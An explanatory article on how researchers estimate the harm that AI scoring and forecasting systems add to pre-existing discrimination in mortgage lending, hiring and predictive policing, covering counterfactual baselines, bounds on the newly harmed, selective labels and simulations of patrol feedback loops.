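# Measuring what AI adds to harms that existed before it, in policing, hiring and lending

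## The harms that came first, and what AI changed in each field

Police officers, employers and lenders treated people unequally long before they used AI. Researchers try to separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway. AI here includes scoring formulas of the kind lenders adopted in the mid-twentieth century, machine-learning models that find patterns in past cases, and the language models behind chatbots. The effect of all these systems is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same decision about the same person both with and without the system.

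In 2019, Crystal Marie and Eskias McDaniels, a Black couple in Charlotte, North Carolina, applied for a mortgage to buy a $375,000 house. They had credit scores of 805 and 725 and earned roughly $100,000 each. Two days before they were to sign, their loan officer called to say that the deal would not close. According to The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage Approval Algorithms* (2021), the officer had submitted the application at least a dozen times to the lender's underwriting department, which decides on loans, and the department had rejected it every time. Crystal Marie McDaniels suspected that an algorithm was rejecting the application and that a person could have overridden it. She was told it was because she worked as a contractor, but her White co-workers were also contractors and had mortgages.

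The software's effect on this couple depends on what a human underwriter would have done with the same file. An underwriter might have accepted the applicant's boss's assurance that her job was safe and approved the loan, in which case the software caused the refusal. But the underwriter might also have turned down any contractor, or turned down this couple because they were Black. The software would then have made no difference to them, even if the refusal was unfair.

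### Counterfactual, baseline and marginal contribution

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or places if the police force, employer or lender had not used the AI system. There is usually more than one alternative to the system, so a study also needs a baseline, the specific alternative that researchers compare it with. The baseline might be human decisions, an older statistical tool or no intervention at all. The marginal contribution of the AI system is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred under the baseline, so a negative figure means the system prevented some harm.

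The hard part of measuring what AI adds is estimating the harm that would have occurred without it. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a Harvard workshop chaired by David Parkes and Rakesh Vohra, explains that an algorithm may make or influence a decision that would have been the same without it. The report also cites work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Virginia, where only some judges appeared to take account of risk scores when they sentenced offenders. If a judge ignores the score, it has no effect on the sentence, even if it is badly biased.

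### What AI does in policing, hiring and lending

Even before police used AI, they stopped, searched and arrested members of some groups more often than those groups' conduct explained. In 2013 a US federal judge ruled that New York City's police had violated the constitutional rights of Black and Hispanic people through street stops.

Police forces now use AI at several points before an officer meets anyone. Patrol forecasting software uses records of past crimes to rank the places where it predicts more, and commanders send cars there. Gunshot detection systems use microphones around a neighbourhood and software that classifies loud bangs, and dispatchers send officers to the spot when the system registers a shot. Facial recognition compares a face from a camera or photograph with a database and returns likely matches. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* counts gunshot detection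 and hotspot forecasting among the early examples, and says most small and mid-sized US agencies are just starting to use AI. Canadian police services are using or exploring all three technologies without any AI-specific law, according to the UBC AI & Criminal Justice Initiative's *AI & Policing* (2026). The British government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

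The right baseline is what would have happened without the tool, and it differs from tool to tool. Without software directing it, a patrol car would have gone to a different street, or perhaps to the same one because a sergeant picked it from a map. A gunshot alert may only duplicate a resident's emergency call, or it may bring officers to a place where nobody would have called. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) describes these tools as spreading amid chronic staff shortages, so in some places the realistic alternative is that no officer comes.

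Vehicle stops show how AI's effect on one person can differ from its effect on a whole population. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans licence plate reader records and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. A driver stopped because of such a flag would probably not have been stopped without it. It is harder to say whether unjustified stops became more common overall, since without the flags the same officers might have stopped other drivers on a hunch.

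Employers have long turned down applicants because of race, sex or age while accepting others with the same qualifications, as researchers have shown by sending out matched applications under different names. Employers now use AI mostly in the early stages of hiring, when a few recruiters have to deal with many applicants. Resume-scoring software ranks applicants by comparing their resumes with the job description or with the resumes of people the employer hired before, and a recruiter may read only the highest-ranked ones. In game-based tests, applicants play short computer games, and a model estimates traits such as attention or appetite for risk from how they play. In AI interviews, applicants answer questions on video or talk with a language model, and software scores their answers.

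Human recruiters make mistakes, but different recruiters make different ones. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* treats scale as one of the new elements algorithms introduce, because software that processes thousands of resumes repeats the same error across all of them. The report also cites Bo Cowgill's finding, in one case, that algorithmic resume screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates. The effect of software depends largely on what the employer would have done without it. Faced with a thousand applicants, a recruiter might have skimmed every resume, rejected everyone without a degree, or left most of the pile unread.

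Of the three fields, lending has the longest written record. From the 1930s, US lenders and officials marked certain Black and immigrant neighbourhoods as too risky for investment, a practice called redlining. Activists showed that banks were still redlining in the 1970s, and in 1975 Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which requires lenders to report their decisions. Alicia Munnell and colleagues then found that in the early 1990s lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar files.

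That finding helped bring in automated underwriting software. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a draft by staff of the mortgage company Freddie Mac, recalls two motives for it, a backlog of applications in the refinancing boom of 1992–93 and calls for more objective decisions after the Munnell study. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae launched their systems in the mid-1990s. The federal government founded both companies, and together they buy about half of all US mortgages.

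Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, explain how these systems work. A lender enters the application, and the software checks it against the loan programme's rules and estimates the risk of default from factors such as the applicant's credit history, savings, debt payments relative to income, and loan relative to the value of the house. Fair lending rules bar the software from using race or a proxy such as postcode. The software returns a recommendation, and a human underwriter makes the final decision, often under stricter standards that the lender has added, known as overlays. Some lenders have since added AI. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of lenders using it at 38% in 2024. Most of them bought outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk.

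Lending software can be compared with other formulas as well as with human judgment. When The Markup investigated, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still required a credit score from a formula built on data from the 1990s. The company behind a competing score estimated that its model would score 37 million Americans who had no score under the older type, almost a third of them Black or Latino. Software that seems harmless compared with a loan officer in 1994 may therefore seem harmful compared with a better formula.

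### Why the 2023 denial rates leave the question open

In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for conventional, first-lien loans to buy a home to live in. Conventional loans have no government insurance, and first-lien loans have first claim on the house. The figures come from the *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that publishes the mortgage records.

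These figures show a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is the narrower case of treating people differently when they are alike in everything relevant except group membership or a stand-in for it, such as their neighbourhood. An underwriter who treats Black applicants worse out of dislike discriminates, and so does one who uses race to guess at risk without any ill will. A lender who refuses everyone with heavy debts produces a disparity if one group has more debt, but does not necessarily discriminate. The CFPB warns that the data omit some legitimate measures of credit risk, and that regulators generally do not judge a lender on the data alone.

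The gap in denial rates between Black and non-Hispanic White applicants was 10.8 percentage points in 2023. Lenders run most applications through underwriting software, but the published rates don't show whether the software widened or narrowed the gap. That depends on how human underwriters would have decided the same applications without it. To take two invented examples, if they would have refused 20% of the Black applicants and 7% of the White applicants, the gap would have been 13 points, and the software would have narrowed it. If they would have refused 13% and 5%, the gap would have been 8 points, and the software would have widened it.

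The software's recommendations alone do not settle the matter. Bhutta and colleagues studied confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that included both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision. The software did not recommend approving 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, and lenders refused 18% and 8%, respectively. Since the software did not use race, the gap in its recommendations must come from its other inputs. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average than White applicants and borrowed more relative to the value of the house.

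Some of that difference goes back to older unequal treatment. According to The Markup, for example, payday lenders usually open branches in neighbourhoods where most residents are people of color, and they report only missed payments to the credit bureaus, while banks report good behaviour as well as bad. The older harm therefore affects the lending decision through the credit report. A human underwriter reads the same report, so the software adds to the harm only to the extent that it gives the report more weight than the underwriter would have.

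Studies that try to isolate discrimination run into missing data. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) compared applications from 2018 to 2024 that were similar in income, debt and loan size and went to the same lender, and still found Black applicants 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied. But public records contain no credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues, who had the scores and the underwriting software's recommendations, found a gap of 2 points, and they attribute at least part of it to risk factors they could not see. Their method resembles Munnell's, so the fall from the gap of about 8 points in her study to 2 is probably real. Underwriting software spread over the same period, but Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair lending law. Comparing two dates thirty years apart cannot show how much each contributed.

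### Adding, reducing, relocating

Compared with a baseline, AI may increase the harm or reduce it. It may also shift the harm to other people, other places or another stage of the decision while the total changes little.

All three possibilities appear in data from Gates and colleagues. They took nearly 1,000 loans to lower-income borrowers that human underwriters had assessed in 1993 and 1994, and ran the files through two versions of Freddie Mac's software. The humans had rated 51.5% of the files acceptable and marked the rest for caution. The 1995 version accepted 44.8%, but it disagreed with the humans on about 48% of the files. Files that the humans had accepted and the software marked for caution made up 27.5% of the total (the newly harmed, if caution leads to refusal), and files that the humans had marked for caution and the software accepted made up 20.8% (the newly spared). Compared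 with the human ratings, the 1995 version therefore tightened access slightly and changed who got it, while the 2000 version widened access a great deal, accepting 87.4% of the same files.

The study has obvious limits. Freddie Mac's staff were assessing their own product, the files came from a single lender's affordable housing scheme, and every borrower had received a loan. The last limit also made the comparison possible, because the staff could check who fell behind on payments. Borrowers accepted only by the 1995 software fell seriously behind at about a fifth of the average rate, and those accepted only by the humans did so at 1.75 times the average.

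A harm can also move from one stage of a decision to another, which a study of refusals alone would miss. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) distinguishes four points at which a mortgage application can end: the applicant leaves it incomplete, the applicant withdraws, the lender refuses, or the applicant turns down an approved loan. If software made refusals fairer while loan officers gave some applicants less help with their paperwork, the disparity could shift from refusals to incomplete files. It is unknown whether this has happened, but Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers who obtained a loan were far more likely than White borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. Lenders find this part of the process hard to automate.

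### The comparisons researchers make

Researchers estimate the missing baseline in several ways, which differ in what they set against the AI system.

| Kind of evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Simulation | A model of a city or a pool of applicants with the AI system, against the same model with another way of deciding |
| Randomised field experiment | People or places that chance assigns to handling with the AI system, against those it assigns to the usual practice |
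| Natural experiment | The change where an organisation introduced or withdrew the system, against the change over the same time elsewhere |
| Threshold comparison | People just above the score at which the decision changes, against people just below it |
| Audit study | Responses to matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership |
| Records of a deployed system | Outcomes of different groups under the system, or its output against human decisions on the same files |
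| Substitution argument | The harm that occurred, against a reasoned estimate of how much would have come about by another route |

In several of these comparisons, AI assesses both groups. A threshold comparison measures how landing on the wrong side of a cut-off affects a person. It doesn't measure what would happen if the lender stopped using scores.

The audit by Agarwal and colleagues has the same feature. They took 8,373 mortgage applications from 2023 and gave each one twice to four small open language models, once with its real neighbourhood data and once with data from a nearby, mostly White neighbourhood with similar income. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of the New York applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods with the real data and 34.0% after the swap. This is good evidence of discrimination, with neighbourhood standing in for ethnicity. Agarwal and colleagues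 call the two versions "counterfactual", but theirs is a different counterfactual, in which the same applicant lives in another neighbourhood and faces the same model.

The real lenders had refused all 8,373 applications, so the model would have approved almost half of the New York group that they had turned away. Because the sample contains nobody whom a lender had approved, it cannot show how many people the model would newly refuse.

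Randomised experiments avoid this trouble because they include a baseline, but *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* acknowledges that people may find it repugnant to make some decisions at random. For credit, the report cites a compromise from Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, in which the lender approves everyone whose score is high enough and some of the remaining applicants at random. The lender would then see how many of the people the score turns away would have repaid.

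## How to define and calculate a marginal harm

An AI system's marginal contribution to harm can be zero even if the system harmed hundreds of people, provided it spared as many others. To separate the two effects, statisticians give each person two potential outcomes, one with the AI system and one without it, although only one of them ever happens.

Let Y(1) be 1 if a person suffers the harm when the organisation uses AI, and 0 if not. Define Y(0) the same way for the same person under the baseline. The harm could be an unjustified police stop, a rejected job application or a wrongly refused loan. Some people suffer it in both cases and some in neither. The newly harmed suffer it only when the organisation uses AI (Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0), and the newly spared suffer it only under the baseline (Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1).

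The share of people who suffer the harm with AI, written P(Y(1)=1), is made up of those who suffer it either way and the newly harmed. The share under the baseline, P(Y(0)=1), is made up of those who suffer it either way and the newly spared. Subtracting the second share from the first cancels the people who suffer either way:

P(Y(1)=1) − P(Y(0)=1) = share newly harmed − share newly spared

This is the net change. A study can estimate the left side from two totals, but the two terms on the right are much harder to estimate.

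### A worked example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and all of them would repay, so that every refusal is a mistake. Loan officers would refuse 200 of them and the AI system would refuse 180. The net change is 20 fewer wrongful refusals, or minus 2 percentage points.

We cannot tell from the totals whether the 180 people are among the 200. Given the totals and the number of newly harmed applicants, n, we can fill in the rest of the table.

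| | AI approves | AI refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers approve | 800 − n | n (newly harmed) | 800 |
| Loan officers refuse | 20 + n (newly spared) | 180 − n | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

No cell can be negative, so n lies anywhere from 0 to 180. If n is 0, the system refuses 180 of the same people as the officers and lets the other 20 through. If n is 180, it approves all 200 people the officers would have turned away and refuses 180 whom they would have approved. Both cases produce the same totals. The limits are called Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and in general they are:

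max{0, P(Y(1)=1) − P(Y(0)=1)} ≤ share newly harmed ≤ min{P(Y(1)=1), P(Y(0)=0)}

If more people are harmed under AI than under the baseline, the number of newly harmed people must be at least the difference, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because everyone newly harmed is harmed under AI and would have escaped harm under the baseline, so they cannot outnumber either the people harmed under AI or the people unharmed under the baseline.

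Now split the applicants into two groups of 500.

| | Loan officers refuse | AI refuses | Newly harmed | Newly spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 90 | 10 to 90 | 0 to 80 |
| Group B | 120 | 90 | 0 to 90 | 30 to 120 |
| Everyone | 200 | 180 | 10 to 180 | 30 to 200 |

The officers would have refused loans to 16% of group A and 24% of group B, while the system refuses 18% of each. The system closes the gap between the groups and refuses fewer people in total, but at least 10 people in group A lose a loan that the officers would have given them. This harm can't be inferred from the totals alone, which are also consistent with the system newly harming nobody.

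Dividing the applicants in other ways can narrow the range further. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 are contractors, of whom the officers would refuse 140 and the system only 20. Among the other 850, the officers would refuse 60 and the system 160. At most 10 contractors can be newly harmed, because the officers would have approved only 10. Among the others, between 100 and 160 are newly harmed, so the total is between 100 and 170. A characteristic tightens the bounds most when it predicts the decisions well.

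An assumption about how closely the two ways of deciding agree also helps. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the two totals are known, the correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) determines the share of newly harmed people. If the correlation is zero, the system refuses 18% of the 800 people the officers would have approved, the same rate as for everyone else, which is 144 people. If it is positive, which is plausible when the officers and the software read the same credit report, 144 is the maximum. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 67.

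But the correlation between human and software decisions can be weak. In the Freddie Mac comparison by Gates and colleagues, the 1995 software and the human underwriters agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. If the software had marked the same number of files for caution independently of the human ratings, 28.4% of all files would have been newly harmed, close to the actual 27.5%. But the sample included only approved loans, which may have excluded applications that both would have rejected.

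### Why a perfect trial cannot count the newly harmed

Suppose the lender randomly assigns millions of applicants to officers who use the software or officers who don't. The trial gives very accurate refusal rates for both groups. But each applicant goes through only one process, so the lender never observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, however many applicants take part.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of newly harmed people the "fraction negatively affected". In his example, a website tests an old version against a new one, and half of the users shown each version click a button. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. Kallus proves that even unlimited data cannot determine the fraction, except in degenerate cases, such as when everybody with the same recorded characteristics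 would have the same outcome under one of the two options.

Wu and colleagues point out that randomisation does not narrow the bounds either. It makes the two rates comparable but does not show how far the two sets of people overlap. Wu and colleagues also note that the lower bound is zero in any group where the average effect is favourable. The zero for group B in the loan example is therefore not evidence that the system harmed no one there.

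### Running the software silently

An organisation can avoid part of this problem by having the software produce a recommendation for every case while people decide without seeing it. Researchers then have both the software's recommendation and the human decision for the same person.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses data of this kind from Dane County, Wisconsin. When police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, leads to a recommendation of one or the other. The researchers computed the recommendation for all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it only in cases selected at random.

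In 943 cases, the judge did not see the formula's recommendation. The formula recommended cash bail in 195 of these cases where the judge did not require it, and release in 89 where the judge required cash bail. If the formula had replaced the judge, a net 106 more people would have faced cash bail. This increase can be calculated exactly, without bounds, because both the judge's decisions and the formula's recommendations are on record.

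The silent comparison is a poor guide to what happens when the judge sees the recommendation and still makes the decision. The judge required cash bail in 25.6% of the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation and in 25.2% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. The formula alone would have required cash bail in 36.5% of those 943 cases. The judge agreed with the formula about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

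A silent run also cannot show what would have happened if the software had changed a decision. If the formula would have released someone whom the judge held on cash bail, nobody can see whether that person would have come back to court. The 1,000 applicants above were assumed to be creditworthy, but a real lender does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid.

### Selective labels

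This gap in the data is called the selective labels problem, because researchers see an outcome only for people who received one particular decision. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example from LendingClub, a US online lender. In 2012 it issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications, 86% of the total. Nobody knows whether those rejected applicants would have repaid.

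Testing a new scoring model only on approved loans is therefore misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. The data include only people the old process approved, so if the new model's main advantage is recognising good borrowers whom the old process rejected, the test can't detect that advantage.

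Researchers have several ways to deal with the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, and each relies on an assumption that the loan records cannot confirm. The simplest is to predict those outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, so that a lender can measure disparities over everyone who applied. The model learns from the repayments of accepted applicants, so its predictions will be inaccurate if loan officers turned people down for reasons not recorded in the file, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

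Mansouri replaces the single prediction with a range. The analyst chooses a limit on how much the odds of default can differ between approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics, and then calculates every result that this limit allows. At LendingClub, 16.2% of approved borrowers defaulted. As a rough illustration, suppose that all applicants had the same recorded characteristics, and that the odds of default among rejected applicants were between half and twice the odds among approved borrowers. Between 8.8% and 27.9% of rejected applicants would then have defaulted. On that assumption, LendingClub turned away between 243,000 and 308,000 applications that would have led to repaid loans. The limit has to come from outside the data, and a factor of two may be too small for people whom a lender rejected.

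Recovering missing outcomes is better than making assumptions about them. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayments and then revealing some of them. Revealing the roughly 16% of hidden outcomes that most affected the estimate of the model's worst errors removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing the same share at random removed 16%. A lender could recover outcomes by approving some low-scoring applicants at random, as Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, or by checking whether people it refused repaid a similar loan elsewhere.

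Researchers can also use differences between decision-makers to observe outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Suppose chance assigns applicants to a lenient officer who approves 80% or a strict one who approves 60%. The lenient officer's loans show how many of the people whom only the strict officer would refuse go on to repay, but not whether the 20% whom the lenient officer also refuses would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention studies that use this approach, and others that use score thresholds or the staggered introduction of an algorithm.

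Their own solution is to randomise whether the human sees the recommendation. In an invented example, a lender randomly divides 2,000 loan applicants into two equal groups. Officers working alone approve 700 of their 1,000, and 650 of these repay. Officers with the software approve 720, and 672 repay. Because the division is random, both groups should contain about the same number, N, of people who would repay if approved. The officers alone wrongly refused N − 650 people, and the officers with software wrongly refused N − 672. The software group therefore had about 22 fewer wrongful refusals, whatever N is. The lender learns the net change but not how many good applicants it refused, and the newly harmed remain unknown for the reasons Kallus gives.

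In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the formula's recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. They could only calculate bounds on how often the formula alone would have made mistakes, because it decided no defendant's case by itself. The bounds were narrow enough to show that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse. These results come from interim data on one county.

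### A formal definition of harm

So far, harm has been a yes-or-no matter. Philosophers have a more general definition, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had it not been performed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare a person's actual utility, a number for how well off the person is, with the utility the person would have had under a default action. The default action plays the part of the baseline:

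harm = expected value of max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility}

Swapping the two utilities in the same formula gives the benefit. The gain in expected utility from an action then equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. With yes-or-no outcomes, this is the earlier identity with the signs reversed.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. The mild treatment kills no one who would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. Half of the people the risky treatment kills would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1. Its benefit is also larger, 0.4 against 0.3, because it saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died.

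A trial could not tell these treatments apart, because it would record 20% of patients dying with either treatment and 50% without. Those results are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients being newly harmed. Richens and colleagues arrive at 0 and 0.1 because they specify how each treatment works in a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each outcome from its causes. Nobody has such a model of a loan officer, so in lending the definition mostly clarifies which quantity the bounds apply to.

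They also propose giving harm extra weight, so that a decision-maker would prefer the mild treatment. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, objects with an example from Russian roulette. A player holds a gun with one bullet in six chambers and can switch to one with a bullet in seven, which lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two games are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that switching saves a player who would have died, and a 5/42 chance that it kills a player who would have lived. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the rule favors keeping the more dangerous gun.

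Double weight on the newly harmed also changes the choice in the loan example. If the system newly harms 100 people and newly spares 120, that weighting favors keeping the loan officers, even though they wrongly refuse 20 more people. Defenders of unequal weights reply that a doctor may reasonably put avoiding harm ahead of a better average. The post answers that "do no harm" is about a doctor's commitment to an individual patient, which an adjusted average does not capture. The case for unequal weights looks weaker still in lending, where an applicant has as much reason to complain about a wrongful refusal by an officer as by software.

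### When someone else would have caused the harm a moment later

Preemption is a harder problem for any comparison with a baseline. In an example Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob loses his clubs either way, so the simple comparison implies that Alice did not harm him, though most people would say she did.

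They measure the direct harm of Alice's theft by removing only the theft and keeping Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, because Alice got there first, so without the theft Bob keeps his clubs. By this measure, Alice harmed him. The total harm, which allows for Eve's reaction, is still zero. Both figures are correct, but the total harm should not be treated as a judgement of Alice, although people sometimes use it as an excuse.

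Direct harm may not always be the right measure. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The direct harm is large, but the total harm seems to matter more because Alice acted to prevent something worse. The causal structure is the same when Alice steals one dollar from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing two, yet most people would say that Alice harmed him in that case. So the equations alone do not determine which measure to use.

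Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, ask whether the action caused the outcome, and compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the reference point. The difficult choice is then which default utility to use, rather than which default action.

In lending, if the software refuses a creditworthy applicant whom a loan officer would also have refused, then Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 1 for her, and she adds nothing to the net change. She still counts as harmed by the software on the direct measure. The software can therefore wrongly refuse a great many applicants and still have a marginal contribution of zero.

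### Splitting harm into direct and indirect paths

An AI system can also harm people by changing what the humans around it do. For example, a loan officer who sees a low score may stop helping the applicant complete the paperwork. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for separating the direct and indirect routes to harm. It extends Kallus's fraction to cases where the system affects people partly through an intermediate factor, in this example the officer's help.

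The method compares three situations:

- the baseline, with no software and the officer's usual help;
- the software in use, with the officer's help held at its usual level;
- the software in use, with the officer's help at whatever level the software leads to.

Direct harm is the share of people who do worse in the second situation than in the first. Indirect harm is the share who do worse in the third than in the second, and total harm is the share who do worse in the third than in the first.

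Direct and indirect harm do not add up to total harm. For example, half of the applicants might have been approved without the software and refused because of the software alone, but loan officers notice and help them get approved. The other half would have been refused without the software and approved because of the software alone, but the officers give them less help, so they are still refused. Everyone ends up with the same outcome as without the software, so total harm is zero, while direct and indirect harm are each 50%. An audit of final refusals would miss both harms, and would also miss that half of the applicants now depend on the officers' extra help.

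The middle situation never occurs, so no experiment can observe it. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate bounds with a version of the earlier limits that also works for outcomes on a scale, and they use data on people's characteristics to narrow the bounds. In their simulations, these bounds were narrower than those from a simpler estimator and still contained the true values.

Yan and colleagues then applied their method to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly offered poor families housing vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. The experiment involved no AI, but it shows how much researchers can learn from a real trial with such a method. The vouchers improved adults' mental health on average, but Yan and colleagues estimate that at least 31% of adults ended up with worse mental health than they would otherwise have had, and that at least 27% did worse through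 routes other than neighbourhood poverty.

These figures need some caution because the definition counts any worsening, however slight, and the simpler estimator put the lower limit for direct harm at about 12% on the same data. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the neighbourhood a family ends up in and its members' mental health. Random assignment of the vouchers doesn't guarantee this, because families chose where to move. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range ran from 0 to 97%, so even a large randomised experiment left that question almost entirely unanswered.

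## Simulations of predictive policing and its feedback loop

The best-known claim about AI in policing is that patrol software amplifies the bias already in police records. It comes from simulations, in which researchers run a forecasting formula on a computer model of a city. In principle, researchers can simulate the same city with and without the software, a comparison nobody can make by observing a real city. But the early simulations modelled only the city with the software.

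### How a patrol forecast works

Most of these studies copy PredPol, software that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released in 2011. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block, and estimates the rate of crime in each box from the type, place and time of past crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the formula:

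λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t. The background rate μₙ is constant and differs from box to box. The sum runs over every crime i that police recorded in the box before time t. Each crime adds a boost that is largest right after the crime happens, at time tᵢ, and then fades. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the boost fades. The boost is meant to capture burglars returning to areas where they have succeeded, and gangs retaliating.

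For illustration, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary adds θω, or 0.02, and lifts the rate to 0.07. A week later, about half of that boost has gone and the rate is about 0.06. Three burglaries in one day would lift a quieter box, with a background rate of 0.03, to 0.09, so it would rank above the first box.

The boxes with the highest rates go on the patrol map. In Los Angeles, each division's map showed twenty boxes a day, and the department encouraged officers to patrol them whenever they had time to spare (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018).

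Crime forecasting grew out of hot spots policing, which also sends patrols where records show the most crime. Its analysts map the density of crimes over the past month or year, usually without giving recent crimes more weight. Hot spots policing is therefore a natural baseline for forecasting software.

### The feedback loop

Police record more crime where they spend more time. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but officers have always patrolled one more heavily. The records show more drug crime there, so the formula gives its boxes higher rates, and commanders send patrols to them. The officers find more drug crime because they are there to see it, and their new records raise the rates again. In the other neighbourhood the dealing goes unrecorded and the rates stay low.

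Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because a national health survey provides an estimate of drug use that does not depend on the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-White and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

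Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's formula on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the map. The formula would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group.

That run had no feedback, because the software's choices did not change the records. For a second run, they added 20% to the crimes observed in every flagged square and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The forecasts then placed a growing share of predicted crime in the flagged squares.

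PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result does not require the estimates of drug use to be right, since patrols would make even accurate records unrepresentative. That is correct, but the result does require the assumption that patrols turn up 20% more crime. The second run shows what follows from that assumption but gives no evidence that it is true.

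Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically how the loop can run away. In their model, one officer covers two districts, and an urn holds balls of two colours, with one colour for each district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls is the running estimate of where crime happens, and ideally it would match each district's true share of crime.

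If both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours in the urn settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour it started with. If one district has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the 11% district, even though it has just 52% of the crime.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports reach the police whichever district the officer visits. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for records that mix the two sources. Applied to the same two districts, it gives these results:

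| Weight on crimes that patrols find | Patrols that go to the 11% district |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% (residents' reports only) | 52% |

In this model, extreme concentration requires records that come almost entirely from patrols. Ensign and colleagues emphasize the remaining error more. When they ran PredPol's own formula on the Oakland data for a simulated year, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents included.

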